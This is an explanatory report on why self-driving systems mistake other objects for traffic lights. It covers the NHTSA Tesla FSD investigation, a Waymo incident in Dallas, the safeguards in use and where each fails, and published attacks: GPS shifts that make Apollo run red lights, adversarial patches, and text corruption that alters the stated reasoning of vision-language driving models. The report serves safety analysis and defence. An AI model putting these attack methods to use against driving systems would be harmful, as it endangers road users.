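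At least some of the cars in the crash reports appear to have stopped completely before entering the junction. A car that stops at a red light has probably detected a reason to stop, so it is less likely to have missed the signal throughout the approach. The software might have begun to misread the red light after stopping, or it might have responded to a green arrow for another lane. It might also have treated the red light like a stop sign, where a car may go once the way is clear. A look-alike that came into view during the wait, such as a lamp on a passing vehicle, could also explain the error. NHTSA does not endorse any of these explanations or state a cause.

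Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the agency suggested that the problem may be repeatable. Something permanent about the site may therefore have contributed, such as a fixed look-alike, an unusual arrangement of signals, a fault in the stored map or a signal that is hard to see from one lane. The agency understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem at that intersection, but the document doesn't describe what Tesla did, which might have helped identify the cause.

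By 3 December 2025 the total had risen to 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The rise from 58 to 80 is 38 per cent, not the 60 per cent that Electrek (2026) reports. News of an investigation can prompt owners to report older incidents, so the rise is not evidence that the cars had become worse in those eight weeks. Both totals include lane violations as well as red-light violations.

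Calculating an error rate from these counts requires knowing how often the cars met red lights with FSD engaged. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. If each met just one red light a day with FSD engaged, and FSD wrongly went at 1 in 10 million of those lights, the error would occur about once every three and a half days. At 1 in 100,000, it would occur about 29 times a day. Most of these errors would probably go unreported, because the driver would brake in time or nothing would be crossing. The letter to Tesla includes a request for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged, which would at least allow a rate per mile.

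The letter also asks for evidence that could distinguish the five kinds of error. For every crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include the signals and signal states that the system perceived, whether that perception was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA requested videos and recordings of the car's central display, and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. This assessment matters because some owners complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do at a red light.

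Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company repeatedly asked for more time. In January it told NHTSA that a keyword search had produced thousands of records, most of them unrelated to traffic violations, and that 8,313 still needed manual review. Reviewing about 300 records a day would take roughly 28 days, according to a memo by NHTSA (2026).

Electrek reported that in February NHTSA moved the deadline for crash data, including video, to 9 March. A further memo by NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to describe changes to the system's design. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) granted the last extension for the crash timelines, to 17 April. Under it, Tesla would send the agreed data for crashes where it existed and a written account for the others, so even the regulator may never see a record of what the software detected in some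 crashes.

The investigation still appears to be open as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which the agency considers whether a defect may exist. The agency does not seem to have publicly closed it or upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In October 2026, a timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* listed the investigation's opening but no later step.

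In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a different investigation of FSD, which is easy to confuse with this case. In that investigation, NHTSA is examining whether the system responds properly when glare, fog or dust reduces visibility, an issue it had linked to nine crashes, one of them fatal. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* mentions the red-light reports as a separate, active investigation. The two subjects overlap because poor visibility can make a car miss a real red light, but the upgrade is not a finding about look-alikes or about red-light violations in general.

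Digital Trends also describes a Tesla that failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, according to its driver, who swerved at the last moment. If the account is correct, the car most likely missed something real, since a false detection isn't needed to explain what happened.

The public may learn little about causes even after Tesla answers, because the agency's letter allows the company to request confidential treatment and supply a redacted version for publication. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that in the visibility investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with the federal crash records.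 A crash caused by a look-alike could already be among the reports, and no one outside Tesla and the agency would be able to recognise it.

#### Waymo's red light in Dallas

In May 2026, a Waymo taxi in Dallas entered a junction on Irving Boulevard against a red light and drove through moving traffic. Nobody was hurt. A passing driver, whose dashboard camera recorded it, told FOX 4 that the car had kept edging forward, almost as if it were going to turn, before it drove out into the traffic. The only published explanation comes from Waymo.

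Waymo said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, which suggests that the car missed the signal or perhaps misread it. The company did not mention the car mistaking another object for a green light. Some signals have louvres or special lenses that hide them from neighbouring lanes, which could explain the dimming, but Waymo did not say whether this was such a signal. It said only that it was taking steps to address the issue.

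A dim red light does not by itself explain why this car went, because a car that cannot read a signal should normally stop. The software may have classified the signal as switched off. In much of the United States, drivers must treat a signal that is out as a stop sign, so they stop and then go when the way is clear. The car's slow edging forward would fit that rule. The software may instead have followed a green light meant for a different lane. Neither explanation can be confirmed without the car's records, and a look-alike can't be ruled out completely.

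Waymo's problem with school buses also involves red lights, but it has less to do with look-alikes. NHTSA found that Waymo's taxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet by November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency later opened a review of the update because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterward.

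The lights on those buses were real, and the cars were legally required to stop for them. It is not publicly known whether the software missed the lights, misinterpreted them or planned badly. Teaching a car to ignore red lamps mounted on vehicles would help with look-alikes such as tail lights or traffic lights carried on a truck, but the car must still stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing.

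## Which safeguards reject a look-alike, and where do they fail?

Training on hard negatives lowers the number of false lights a detector reports, but some will always remain. Most other safeguards therefore check the detector's output against something else, such as a map, the size of a real signal or the last few frames. Each of them misses certain look-alikes:

| Safeguard | What it rejects | What gets past it |
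|---|---|---|
| Position on a detailed map | The moon on an open road, flags at a service station | Anything close to a mapped signal or in line with it |
| Size and distance | The moon at most distances, small models, signals at the next junction | Lamps and signs of about the right size at about the right distance |
| Agreement over several frames | Reflections that last a frame or two | Anything steady, such as a shop sign |
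| Agreement among signal heads | One false light beside several real ones, under some rules | A false light where the lane has only one signal head |
| Assuming red when a mapped signal is unseen | Nothing, but it makes a missed signal less dangerous | A false green, because the software then has a reading |
| Radio message from the signal | Any look-alike, if the signal transmits | Any look-alike, if it doesn't |
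| Phantom detector | Projected, printed and displayed images | Solid objects in a plausible setting |

### Matching detections to a map

ATLAS, the Karlsruhe software that was hard but not impossible to fool with posters, uses its map later than Apollo does. It runs its detector on the whole image, then compares the results with the map (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025, *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*).

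For each box, the software computes a ray from the camera through the centre of the box and calculates how far the ray passes from each mapped light in a region reaching 180 metres ahead. It then pairs rays with lights to minimise the sum of these distances, using each ray and each light at most once. A pair counts only if the ray passes within 2 metres of the light. A false light on a road without mapped signals therefore has no effect on the driving decision.

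ATLAS chooses all the pairs of rays and mapped lights together, which helps when the car is slightly wrong about its own position. Suppose two signals hang 3 metres apart, and a position error makes both rays pass 1.8 metres to the left of their lights' mapped positions. The ray to the right-hand signal is then only 1.2 metres from the left-hand light, so a rule that picks the nearest light would match it to the wrong one. ATLAS gets it right because the distances add up to 3.6 metres for the correct pairing and 6 metres for the swapped one. But if the detector misses the left-hand signal, only the right-hand ray remains, and it is closer to the left-hand light than to its own.

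A limit much tighter than 2 metres would discard distant signals whenever the car slightly misjudged its heading. But a circle with a 2-metre radius could easily include a shop sign or a street lamp.

A map can also exclude real signals meant for other traffic. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents KITScenes, a dataset whose maps link every traffic light to the lanes it governs. The maps also record which way each light faces and whether it is for cars, bicycles, pedestrians or something else. With this information, software could discard a detection at the position of a pedestrian signal even if it looked exactly like a red light for cars. KITScenes doesn't measure how many false detections the maps would remove.

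### A look-alike in line with the signal

The ray in ATLAS gives the direction of an object but not its distance, so something far behind a signal can match it. Suppose the moon is straight ahead and 3 degrees above the horizontal, and a mapped signal hangs over the road, 5 metres above the camera. The ray to the moon passes within 2 metres of the signal while the car is between 134 and 57 metres away from it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that stretch in five and a half seconds.

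If the detector also finds the real lamp, the software will normally choose it over the moon because it fits the map better. If the detector misses the lamp, the software may read the moon as a yellow light, and ATLAS stops for yellow whenever the car still can. Once the car is within 57 metres of the lamp, the moon no longer fits the map. A car at 50 km/h can stop in about 18 metres, so the software still has time to find a real red light, but the car may already have slowed for a green one.

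A size check would close most of this gap. The software can work out how far away a real lamp would be if it looked as wide as the object, and compare that estimate with the mapped distance to the signal. The moon looks as wide as a 300 mm lamp at 33 metres. The check needs a wide tolerance, because many signals have 200 mm lamps and glare makes a lamp look wider at night. If the software accepts any estimate from half to twice the mapped distance, the moon passes the size check when the signal is between 17 and 66 metres away. It passes the position check only beyond 57 metres, so it passes both only between 57 and 66 metres, which the car covers in about two-thirds of a second. The matching rule that Polley and colleagues describe uses only the ray and doesn't check size.

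Without a map, the car needs another way to measure distance. Lidar would receive no echo from the moon, but it sometimes misses real traffic lights too. Software can also track an object for a few seconds to check whether it grows and rises in the image, as a nearby lamp would when the car approaches. Neither method rules out a lamp of the right size at the right height, such as a red light on a shopfront beside the junction.

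### Temporary signals and outdated maps

Software that relies on a map treats a real signal that is missing from the map the same way it treats a look-alike. Road crews put up portable signals for a few days, and a city may install a permanent one before the map company updates its data. Apollo would not search for such a signal, and ATLAS would detect it but find no mapped light to match it with.

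One compromise is to let an unmapped red light stop the car but never let an unmapped green light override a red. The car would then obey a portable signal at roadworks, but it would also brake for some red shop signs, the error the map was supposed to prevent.

The opposite problem arises when a city removes a signal that is still on the map. A car that assumes red whenever it can't see a mapped light will stop where the signal used to be and may need a person's help to move on. Some maps are incomplete by design. According to Polley and colleagues, the system in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* stored only the lights relevant to the routes its developers had driven, so it would fail if the car took a different turn.

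A car without a detailed map can still use a basic road map. KITScenes also includes basic maps from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. If the map shows no junction for the next kilometre, a traffic light ahead is unlikely. The map helps much less at a junction, where a real signal is likely but the software doesn't know exactly where it is.

### Moving the search window

A map check also depends on the car knowing where it is. The simulated GPS attack on Apollo by Tang and colleagues exploited this, and the outcome depended on how far to the side they moved the car's position:

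| False sideways shift | What the search window contained | What the car did at a red light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m or less | The red light in front of the car | Stopped |
| 3 to 4.5 m | Only the green light at the next intersection | Ran the red light in at least 80% of runs |
| More than 4.5 m | No light | Stopped |

When the light ahead was green, a 5-metre shift made the car stop in every run because the window was empty.

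The attack worked best when it began with the car 24 to 28 metres from the signal. At 22 metres, the car had already decided to stop. If the attack began when the car was much farther away than 28 metres, the car could leave the road before reaching the intersection because it kept steering to correct a position error that didn't exist.

The researchers changed the GPS data inside the software instead of transmitting false satellite signals. They also let Apollo rely on GPS alone. An attacker can't freely set the position of a car that combines GPS with other sensors, although Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that shifted a position estimated this way by up to 10 metres. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an attack is precise enough to move the search window onto a particular green light.

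A size check might stop this attack. A sideways shift of 3 metres leaves the distance to the mapped signal at about 26 metres. If the next intersection is 100 metres away, its green light will look about a quarter of the expected size. The software could reject it, find no other light in the window and stop the car.

A larger error in the car's calculated position could defeat both the size check and the rule of assuming red. Tang and colleagues note that an attacker could make a car that relies only on GPS calculate its position as being on another road without traffic lights. The car might then not look for a signal and could drive through a red light.

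### Several frames

ATLAS stores the last nine detections for each mapped light and gives each a weight equal to the detector's confidence. The weight falls steadily to zero over three seconds, and ATLAS reports the state with the highest total weight. If the detected symbol doesn't match the map, for example a plain disc where the map has an arrow, the software halves the weight.

Suppose a false green competes with a real red, and all detections are recent and have a confidence of 90 per cent. Five false readings out of nine are enough to change the result if the symbol is correct, but it takes seven if the symbol is wrong, because each false reading then has half the weight. If the software misses the real signal, a shop sign detected in every frame can supply all nine readings, so halving the weight only delays the error.

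A brief phantom may also fill the buffer. Two ATLAS cameras feed it, each taking 20 images a second, so if both pick up a light, nine detections take less than a quarter of a second. The stop sign that reliably fooled a Tesla was visible for 0.42 seconds. A false signal shown for that long would fill the buffer if it appeared close enough to a mapped light.

A buffer would have to cover more than 0.84 seconds to outvote 0.42 seconds of false readings. The software would then respond to a real change at least 0.4 seconds late, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres in that time. ATLAS is much quicker, with an average delay of 0.184 seconds between a change of the light and the decision. It needs three to five detections to accept a new state.

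Comparing several cameras on the same car adds little protection against look-alikes. Wu and colleagues' Toronto car combines detections from several cameras, which helps when one has a poor view. But the cameras are close together, so the moon or a shop sign looks much the same in all of them.

### Several signal heads

Many junctions have two or more signal heads for the same movement, and these should always show the same state. Software can use this in different ways. ATLAS takes the state of the head in which it has the most confidence. It could instead take a majority vote, or stop if any head appears red. The table compares these rules in two invented cases, each with three mapped heads and a look-alike that the software has matched to one of them:

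| Rule | Real signal is red: two heads read red (75% and 70%), look-alike reads green (90%) | Real signal is green: two heads read green (90% and 85%), look-alike reads red (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident head | Goes, wrongly | Goes |
| Majority | Stops | Goes |
| Any red | Stops | Stops needlessly |

The ATLAS rule works well when something makes one head harder to read, such as a branch in front of it, because the result then comes from the clear heads. It works less well when the detector is very confident in a look-alike. A majority vote handles both cases in the table, but it can't produce a result when there are only two heads and their readings differ.

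Polley and colleagues tested ATLAS during 230 minutes of autonomous driving in Karlsruhe, and the safety driver never had to correct its response to a traffic light. They compared ATLAS's output with hand-made labels for the first ten minutes. Within 120 metres of a light, the output was right 99.33 per cent of the time, and the remaining errors were delays after a light had changed. The only two wrong changes of state happened further away, when a branch or a post partly hid the only signal for a turn.

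These are good results from a small test. Even if the driver had to intervene once every 77 minutes on average, a 230-minute test would still have about a 5 per cent chance of recording no interventions. The paper also doesn't report how many look-alikes the car passed or which of its safeguards rejected them.

The group found that detectors trained on existing public datasets reported many false lights on structures that looked only slightly like signals. It collected new images that its detector had gotten wrong, including false positives, and added them to the training data. With these and other new images, the YOLO11x detector's score on the ATLAS test set rose from 0.53 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also reflects missed lights and wrong labels, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from fewer false lights.

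### Assuming red

If the map contains a signal for the car's route but the software has no reading for it, ATLAS treats the signal as red. Polley and colleagues report that the early Google system assumed yellow instead.

This rule limits the damage when another safeguard discards a real signal by mistake, because the car stops, but it doesn't reject look-alikes itself. It fails if the software also detects a false green, because the software then has a reading to act on. A wrong "go" normally requires both errors, a missed red and a false green.

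The rule causes problems at signals that are supposed to be dark. Germany has many signals with only a red and a yellow lamp, which stay off until traffic has to stop. If the software treated "off" as "not seen", the car would wait at them for no reason, so the software has to recognise unlit signals reliably.

A car can safely treat a signal that has lost power as red at first, but it needs another rule to get moving again. If that rule is to treat the signal as a stop sign, a car that mistakes a signal hidden by glare for one without power may stop briefly and then drive through a working red light.

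### Radio messages from the signal

Some signals broadcast their state in a standard message called SPaT (signal phase and timing). A second message, called MAP, describes the junction's lanes and links them to the signals. The ATLAS map stores an identification number for each junction and signal that transmits, so the software can match a message to the right light.

A traffic signal's radio message doesn't depend on colour or shape, so a poster, the moon or a shop sign can't change it. But Polley and colleagues report that few signals transmit these messages, so a car that has to work at every junction still needs cameras. In their own test, they ignored the messages even where these were available.

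The software also needs a rule for when the radio and the camera disagree. The paper says ATLAS uses both but not which has priority. Stopping if either reports red would protect the car from a false green on a screen, but it would also let a red look-alike stop the car at a green light despite a correct radio message.

A forged radio message could act as a false signal without any visible object, so the car has to verify who sent it. A position error could also make the car apply a correct message to the wrong lane. Nassi and colleagues expect communication between vehicles and their surroundings to reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks without eliminating them. Some of their phantoms depicted pedestrians, and real pedestrians don't transmit anything that a car could check.

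### Detectors that resist printed patterns

Developers can also make the detector harder to fool. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that generates ten slightly different detectors from random numbers. Each detector receives a copy of the image with the pixels shuffled within small blocks, and is trained to work with such copies. An attacker who computes a patch for one detector can't know which ten the car will use next, and a pattern that fools one of them often fails on the others.

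When a patch hides an object, the ten detectors tend to disagree about it, and the software uses this disagreement to recover the object. One version always runs all ten detectors. The other runs one and generates more only when an object it has been tracking suddenly disappears for three frames.

The outdoor tests used stop signs. With a printed patch on the sign, an ordinary detector failed in 78 per cent of frames at 8 to 12 metres and in all frames at 4 to 8 metres. Averaged over the whole approach from 20 metres, the first version of *AdROD* failed in 2.5 per cent of frames and the second in 5.8 per cent. Both versions did less well on recordings from a car driving at 20 km/h, failing in 22 to 34 per cent of frames, compared with 72 to 76 per cent without protection.

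Wu and colleagues also inserted patches digitally into 505 images of traffic lights:

| Patch beside the traffic light | No defence | AdROD, first version | SAC, an older method that removes patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wide as the light | 44.3% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Wider than the light | 72.9% | 20.2% | 13.1% |

The figures are the shares of images in which the attack succeeded. SAC did better here, but it failed completely against several patches on stop signs. Nobody printed the traffic-light patches or drove a car towards them.

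The protection takes a lot of computing power. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, the first version processed 5.4 images a second, compared with 66.9 for the ordinary detector. At that speed, a filter that waits for three to five readings from one camera would need 0.6 to 0.9 seconds to accept a change. The second version averaged 13.9 images a second during an attack and otherwise ran about as fast as the ordinary detector.

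*AdROD* protects real objects from being hidden or mislabelled, but according to the paper it does not address invented ones. Checking for disagreement between detectors, as it does, would probably not help when the moon is mistaken for a traffic light, because in the paper's tests the ten detectors agreed more about ordinary false positives than about real objects under attack.

### Judging whether an object is real

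Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters to detect phantoms, or objects that aren't really there. After the main detector finds a road sign, four small networks each check one aspect of its image: the light on the sign, its surface, its depth, and its context, meaning whether such a sign belongs in that place. The software combines their results to decide whether the sign is real. A speed-limit sign projected onto leaves, for instance, has the wrong surface and is in the wrong place.

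The light test would need changes before it could work on traffic lights, because real ones glow. It treats a road sign that seems to glow as suspicious, since real signs mostly reflect daylight or headlights. The surface and depth tests could help against posters and screens, but a truck carrying real signal heads would pass both. Only the context test could reject those signal heads, and the network would have to learn from examples that signals don't belong on trucks.

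The researchers' web page gives a true positive rate of 0.994 and a false positive rate of zero. If a phantom counts as a positive, the detector caught 99.4 per cent of phantoms in the test and rejected no real objects. According to news coverage, it caught 97.6 per cent of phantoms and rejected 2 per cent of real objects. Those figures probably come from an earlier version of the detector, because the coverage describes only three networks and omits the one for depth.

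The difference between zero and 2 per cent matters because phantoms are rare. Suppose a car meets 10,000 real signals and 10 phantoms, and the filter works as well on signals as it did in the tests:

| Phantoms caught | Real objects rejected | Number of phantoms caught | Number of real signals rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 2% | about 10 | 200 | 5% |
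| 99.4% | 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 99.4% | 0% | about 10 | 0 | 100% |

At 2 per cent, the filter discards about 20 real signals for every phantom it catches. The middle row is an invented case between the two published results, included because a rate of zero in a test doesn't prove a rate of zero on the road. A filter that makes no mistakes on 1,000 real objects could still have a true error rate as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean rejecting 30 real signals out of 10,000.

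The danger of rejecting a real light depends on the rest of the system. If a car with a detailed map discards a real red light, it defaults to red and stops anyway. A car without a map may detect no signal and drive on, so for that car a filter with a 2 per cent error rate could easily be more dangerous than the phantoms.

It would be safer to let the filter reject only green lights. The filter would then never make the car ignore a real red, and it would still protect against a false green on a screen beside a real signal. If half of the 10,000 signals were green, a 2 per cent error rate would cause about 100 needless stops. The filter would also not reject any false reds.

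## Do end-to-end and vision-language driving models make the same mistake?

End-to-end driving models can probably mistake other objects for traffic lights too, but the evidence is indirect. In simulations, computer-generated patterns made these models stop, distorted images made them run red lights, and the lamps of other vehicles changed their path.

This mistake is also harder to trace in an end-to-end model, because the model may output only a path that ends too soon, without a box around the object it mistook for a traffic light.

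### How a network learns what to stop for

Many end-to-end models learn by imitation. The training data pair camera images with the actions of an expert driver, and training adjusts the network until its own actions match the expert's. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used a penalty whose main part is

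0.5 × |steering error| + 0.45 × |throttle error| + 0.05 × |brake error|.

This formula has no term for traffic lights. If the expert stopped at a red light, the penalty makes the network more likely to stop in similar images, but it doesn't indicate which pixels were the reason to stop.

Any pattern that often accompanies stopping can therefore become a cue. Suppose the expert is braking or stationary in 2,000 of 10,000 training images, and a red glow from a signal or a brake light appears in 1,800 of those 2,000 and in 800 of the other 8,000. A network that relied only on red glow would predict a 69 per cent chance of a stop when it detected one, even from a red shop sign, and about a 3 per cent chance when it didn't.

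These numbers are invented, and a real network will learn a finer distinction if doing so lowers the penalty often enough. Training images in which the expert drives past a red shop sign help, much as hard negatives help a detector. But the model outputs no boxes, so developers can't find such images by listing false ones. They have to look for needless braking and then work out what caused it.

Researchers call it causal confusion when a network learns a pattern that merely accompanies the right action. One well-known case is the inertia problem. In the training data, a stationary car usually stays stationary, so a network that receives the car's speed as an input may learn not to accelerate when the car is stationary. The car may then stop correctly at a red light and stay there after the light turns green.

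### A green light among the red ones

Cultrera and colleagues tried to fix the inertia problem in the CARLA driving simulator. They gave the network a first stage that decides only whether to stop or go. This stage is trained with labels for three reasons to stop: a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. A second stage then produces the steering, throttle and brake commands.

The extra stage cut the rate of traffic-light violations from 38 to 14 per cent in familiar surroundings. In a new town with new weather, it cut the rate only from 75 to 52 per cent. Labels that give the reason for a stop seem to help a network find the right cue, but much of what this network learned did not carry over to the new conditions.

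The researchers then examined 50 runs in which the car still got stuck at a traffic light. They took the part of the image that had most influenced the stop-or-go decision and searched the training images for the parts the network represented most similarly. When the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red traffic light in 56 per cent of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18 per cent and a vehicle in 3 per cent. In the failures the paper illustrates, the network located the traffic light correctly but represented the green light much like red ones.

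The signal was real in the simulated world, so the error is more like misreading a light's state than detecting a light that isn't there. The matches don't prove what kept the car stopped, because the researchers didn't alter the representation to see whether the car would move. However, in one successful crossing they show, all the closest matches were green lights, which fits their explanation.

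The same thing could happen with a look-alike if the network represented a red sign much as it represents red signals. Cultrera and colleagues note that a car would wait indefinitely if it mistook part of its surroundings for a red light. They also suggest that the movement of other vehicles can get a stuck car moving again, so a false red might hold a car longer on an empty street than in traffic.

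### Patterns that stop the car

A complete driving system usually contains more than a neural network, and the other parts can correct some of the network's errors. Wong, Li and colleagues tested this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). They used TCP, NEAT and Rails, three open-source systems that steer by camera images, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software.

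This was a general image attack, and the patterns did not have to look like traffic lights. The researchers had a copy of each network, as the Karlsruhe group did for its posters, and computed a patch to lie on the road. TCP and NEAT output waypoints, which are positions the car should reach over the next moments. To stop the car, the patch had to pull those points towards it by minimising

A = Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²),

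where xᵢ and yᵢ give the position of waypoint i relative to the car. If every waypoint lies at the car's own position, A is zero and the planned speed is zero too.

All three systems stopped at the patch and failed to complete the route. In all three trials with TCP, the car did not stop for a patch of random noise or for one computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting, so the specific pattern mattered, not just the presence of a strange object on the road. However, the patch was more like a screen lying on the road than a printed sheet, because the researchers switched off the lighting effects on it and made it emit its own colours after simulated daylight had bleached them.

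Attempts to steer the car out of its lane failed, even though the patches changed the networks' planned direction. TCP and NEAT compare the planned direction with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rule, probably because of the controller that converts its waypoints into steering commands.

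The GPS rule can't prevent a needless stop or keep a car from driving straight through a red light, because in both cases the car stays on its route. A rule against either error would need separate information about the signal, such as a map or a radio message.

### Distorted images and real red lights

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) counted red-light violations by two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one 1,130-metre route in CARLA with heavy traffic. It tested three general attacks on the camera images. The first blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added coloured stripes like those produced by electromagnetic interference. The third made tiny pixel changes that cause object detectors to report "ghost objects". The other sensors worked normally.

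The paper gives these counts of red-light violations for blur and ghost objects:

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Blur in every frame | 3 | 1 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 0 | 1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 0 | 1 |
| Ghost objects, total for six settings | 1 | 5 |

Continuous blur reduced Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13. The score combines distance completed with penalties for violations. Interfuser generally lost less, and Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, a set of constraints applied after the network. Across the table's nine attack settings, Interfuser had seven collisions and Transfuser had 36. But Interfuser ran a red light in eight of those settings, compared with two for Transfuser. The controller may therefore protect better against collisions than against misread signals.

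However, the comparison is weak because the table shows one result per setting. Interfuser's run without an attack also timed out after 74 per cent of the route, so it is unclear how the system would normally have handled any lights in the rest of it. Interfuser did complete the route without a violation in three of the tests with coloured stripes.

Of the three attacks, the one that adds ghost objects is most similar to a look-alike because it gives the network evidence of things that are not there. But the ghost objects exist only in the image data, and the attack did not specifically create traffic lights. The violations show that a network under attack can run a real red light, but not that it mistook something else for a green one.

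Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for these attacks. It checks whether three overlapping camera views and two successive frames are consistent, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. A steady red shop sign would probably pass this check.

### Lamps on other vehicles

Real lamps that are not traffic signals can influence newer models. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, tested two end-to-end systems in a simulator built from recorded drives. One was Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model (an end-to-end model built on one trained on images and text) that can state its reasoning in words. The other was openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

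The researchers ran 288 difficult scenarios with and without other vehicles' brake lights and turn signals, keeping everything else the same. With the lights showing, the car's path shifted by more than 10 cm in 24.3 per cent of scenarios for Alpamayo 1.5 and 21.5 per cent for openpilot.

In many scenarios, the lights were not visible to the front camera. They changed Alpamayo's input images in 36 per cent of scenarios, and its path shifted in 67 per cent of those, by an average of 0.77 metres. That is about 24 per cent of all scenarios, so nearly all the shifts must have occurred where the images differed. Random variation between runs is therefore an unlikely explanation.

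A changed path may be correct, because a brake light is a good reason to slow down. Hu and colleagues show that small lamps in the image affect both models, but not whether the models can distinguish a brake light from a red traffic light or a shop sign. They also don't report separate results for brake lights and turn signals, or count how often the car stopped.

### Models that describe the scene

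Researchers can also look for mistakes in vision-language models by asking them questions about a scene. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 54 teams tried to make two driving models, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins, give wrong answers. Each of the two rounds used 200 scenes with six camera images per scene, and the second model's identity was secret. Teams could change the images and add short endings to the questions, so the competition tested general attacks on images and text.

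The winning team blurred the parts of the images that mattered for an answer, such as a traffic light, and printed rows of meaningless yellow characters over all six images. In the team's own tests on a substitute model, the answers scored 74.5 out of 100 for correctness with the blur alone, 64.7 with the characters alone and 54.4 with both. Replacing the characters with real words weakened the attack, raising the score to 64.4. The characters therefore seem to have worked as visual clutter, not as text.

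The formula behind the team's winning score of 76.63 rewarded small changes to the images and short text as well as wrong answers, so the score is not the percentage of wrong answers. More importantly, the competition scored only the models' answers, and a right or wrong answer about a traffic light doesn't establish whether the model would brake for it.

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the reasons Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 give and how they drive. The researchers left the camera images unchanged and corrupted only the text instructions, using scrambled words, random capitals and character errors like those a speech-recognition system might introduce. The study shows how far a model's stated reasons explain its behaviour, though it did not test look-alikes or image attacks.

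The researchers changed parts of Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 76 to 89 per cent of cases on recorded scenes, where they could try many corruptions. In a simulator, where the car's actions affected what it saw next and each step allowed only one attempt, they changed the reasoning in up to 62 per cent of runs and worsened the path in up to 72 per cent. A simple rule-based filter on the text prevented many of these failures.

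Changes in the model's reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in its path. Often the model gave a different reason but drove much the same way, and sometimes the path changed a lot while the reason barely changed. If Alpamayo stopped beside a red shop sign and said it was stopping for a red light, that would be a useful clue, but it would not prove that the sign had caused the stop. To test that, engineers would have to remove the sign and rerun the scene.

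### Does understanding the whole scene help?

General knowledge and wider visual context could plausibly help driving models avoid this mistake, but the available studies provide little evidence that they do. Supporters of vision-language models expect general knowledge to help in unusual situations. A model that has learned about the moon, flags and trucks carrying cargo might recognise them where a narrow traffic-light detector detects only a coloured disc. An end-to-end model can also use the rest of the picture, such as the lack of a junction or cars ahead that are not stopping.

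Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LightEMMA*, tested whether general progress in these models makes them better drivers. They gave 15 models from five families the same instructions, a front camera image and three seconds of driving history, without any extra training for driving. The test covered 3,908 frames of real driving, with real lights and no attack. The researchers measured how far each predicted path lay from the one that the human driver took:

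| Family | Average error, oldest to newest model tested |
|---|---|
| GPT | 1.07 m, 1.07 m, 1.17 m |
| Claude | 1.08 m, 1.25 m, 1.44 m |
| Gemini | 1.25 m, 1.54 m, 1.10 m |
| Qwen | 1.69 m, 1.45 m, 1.21 m |

Only Qwen improved with each generation. The fifth family, LLaMA, included models of very different sizes, which makes its generations harder to compare.

Qiao and colleagues also give six examples of individual failures. Two concern differing responses to stop signals, and they list conflicting visual cues as a recurring difficulty. In another, the car had just completed a right turn, and the models predicted that it would keep turning although the road ahead was straight. This resembles the inertia problem, since the models relied on the car's earlier motion and gave too little weight to the image.

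A model trained to drive, such as Alpamayo, might still perform better. The average error is also a poor measure of how models handle traffic lights, which matter in only some frames. The general models were too slow to drive a car anyway. The fastest took 4.5 seconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 62 metres in that time.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) found that the same patches could mislead three models that specialise in driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In the CARLA simulator, the researchers placed one computed patch on a bus shelter to make the models recommend driving on towards a pedestrian, and another on a billboard to make them recommend steering into a barrier. A patch computed for one model kept 73 to 91 per cent of its effectiveness against another.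 It produced the intended error in 65 to 79 per cent of frames, often enough to defeat many filters that wait for several frames to agree.

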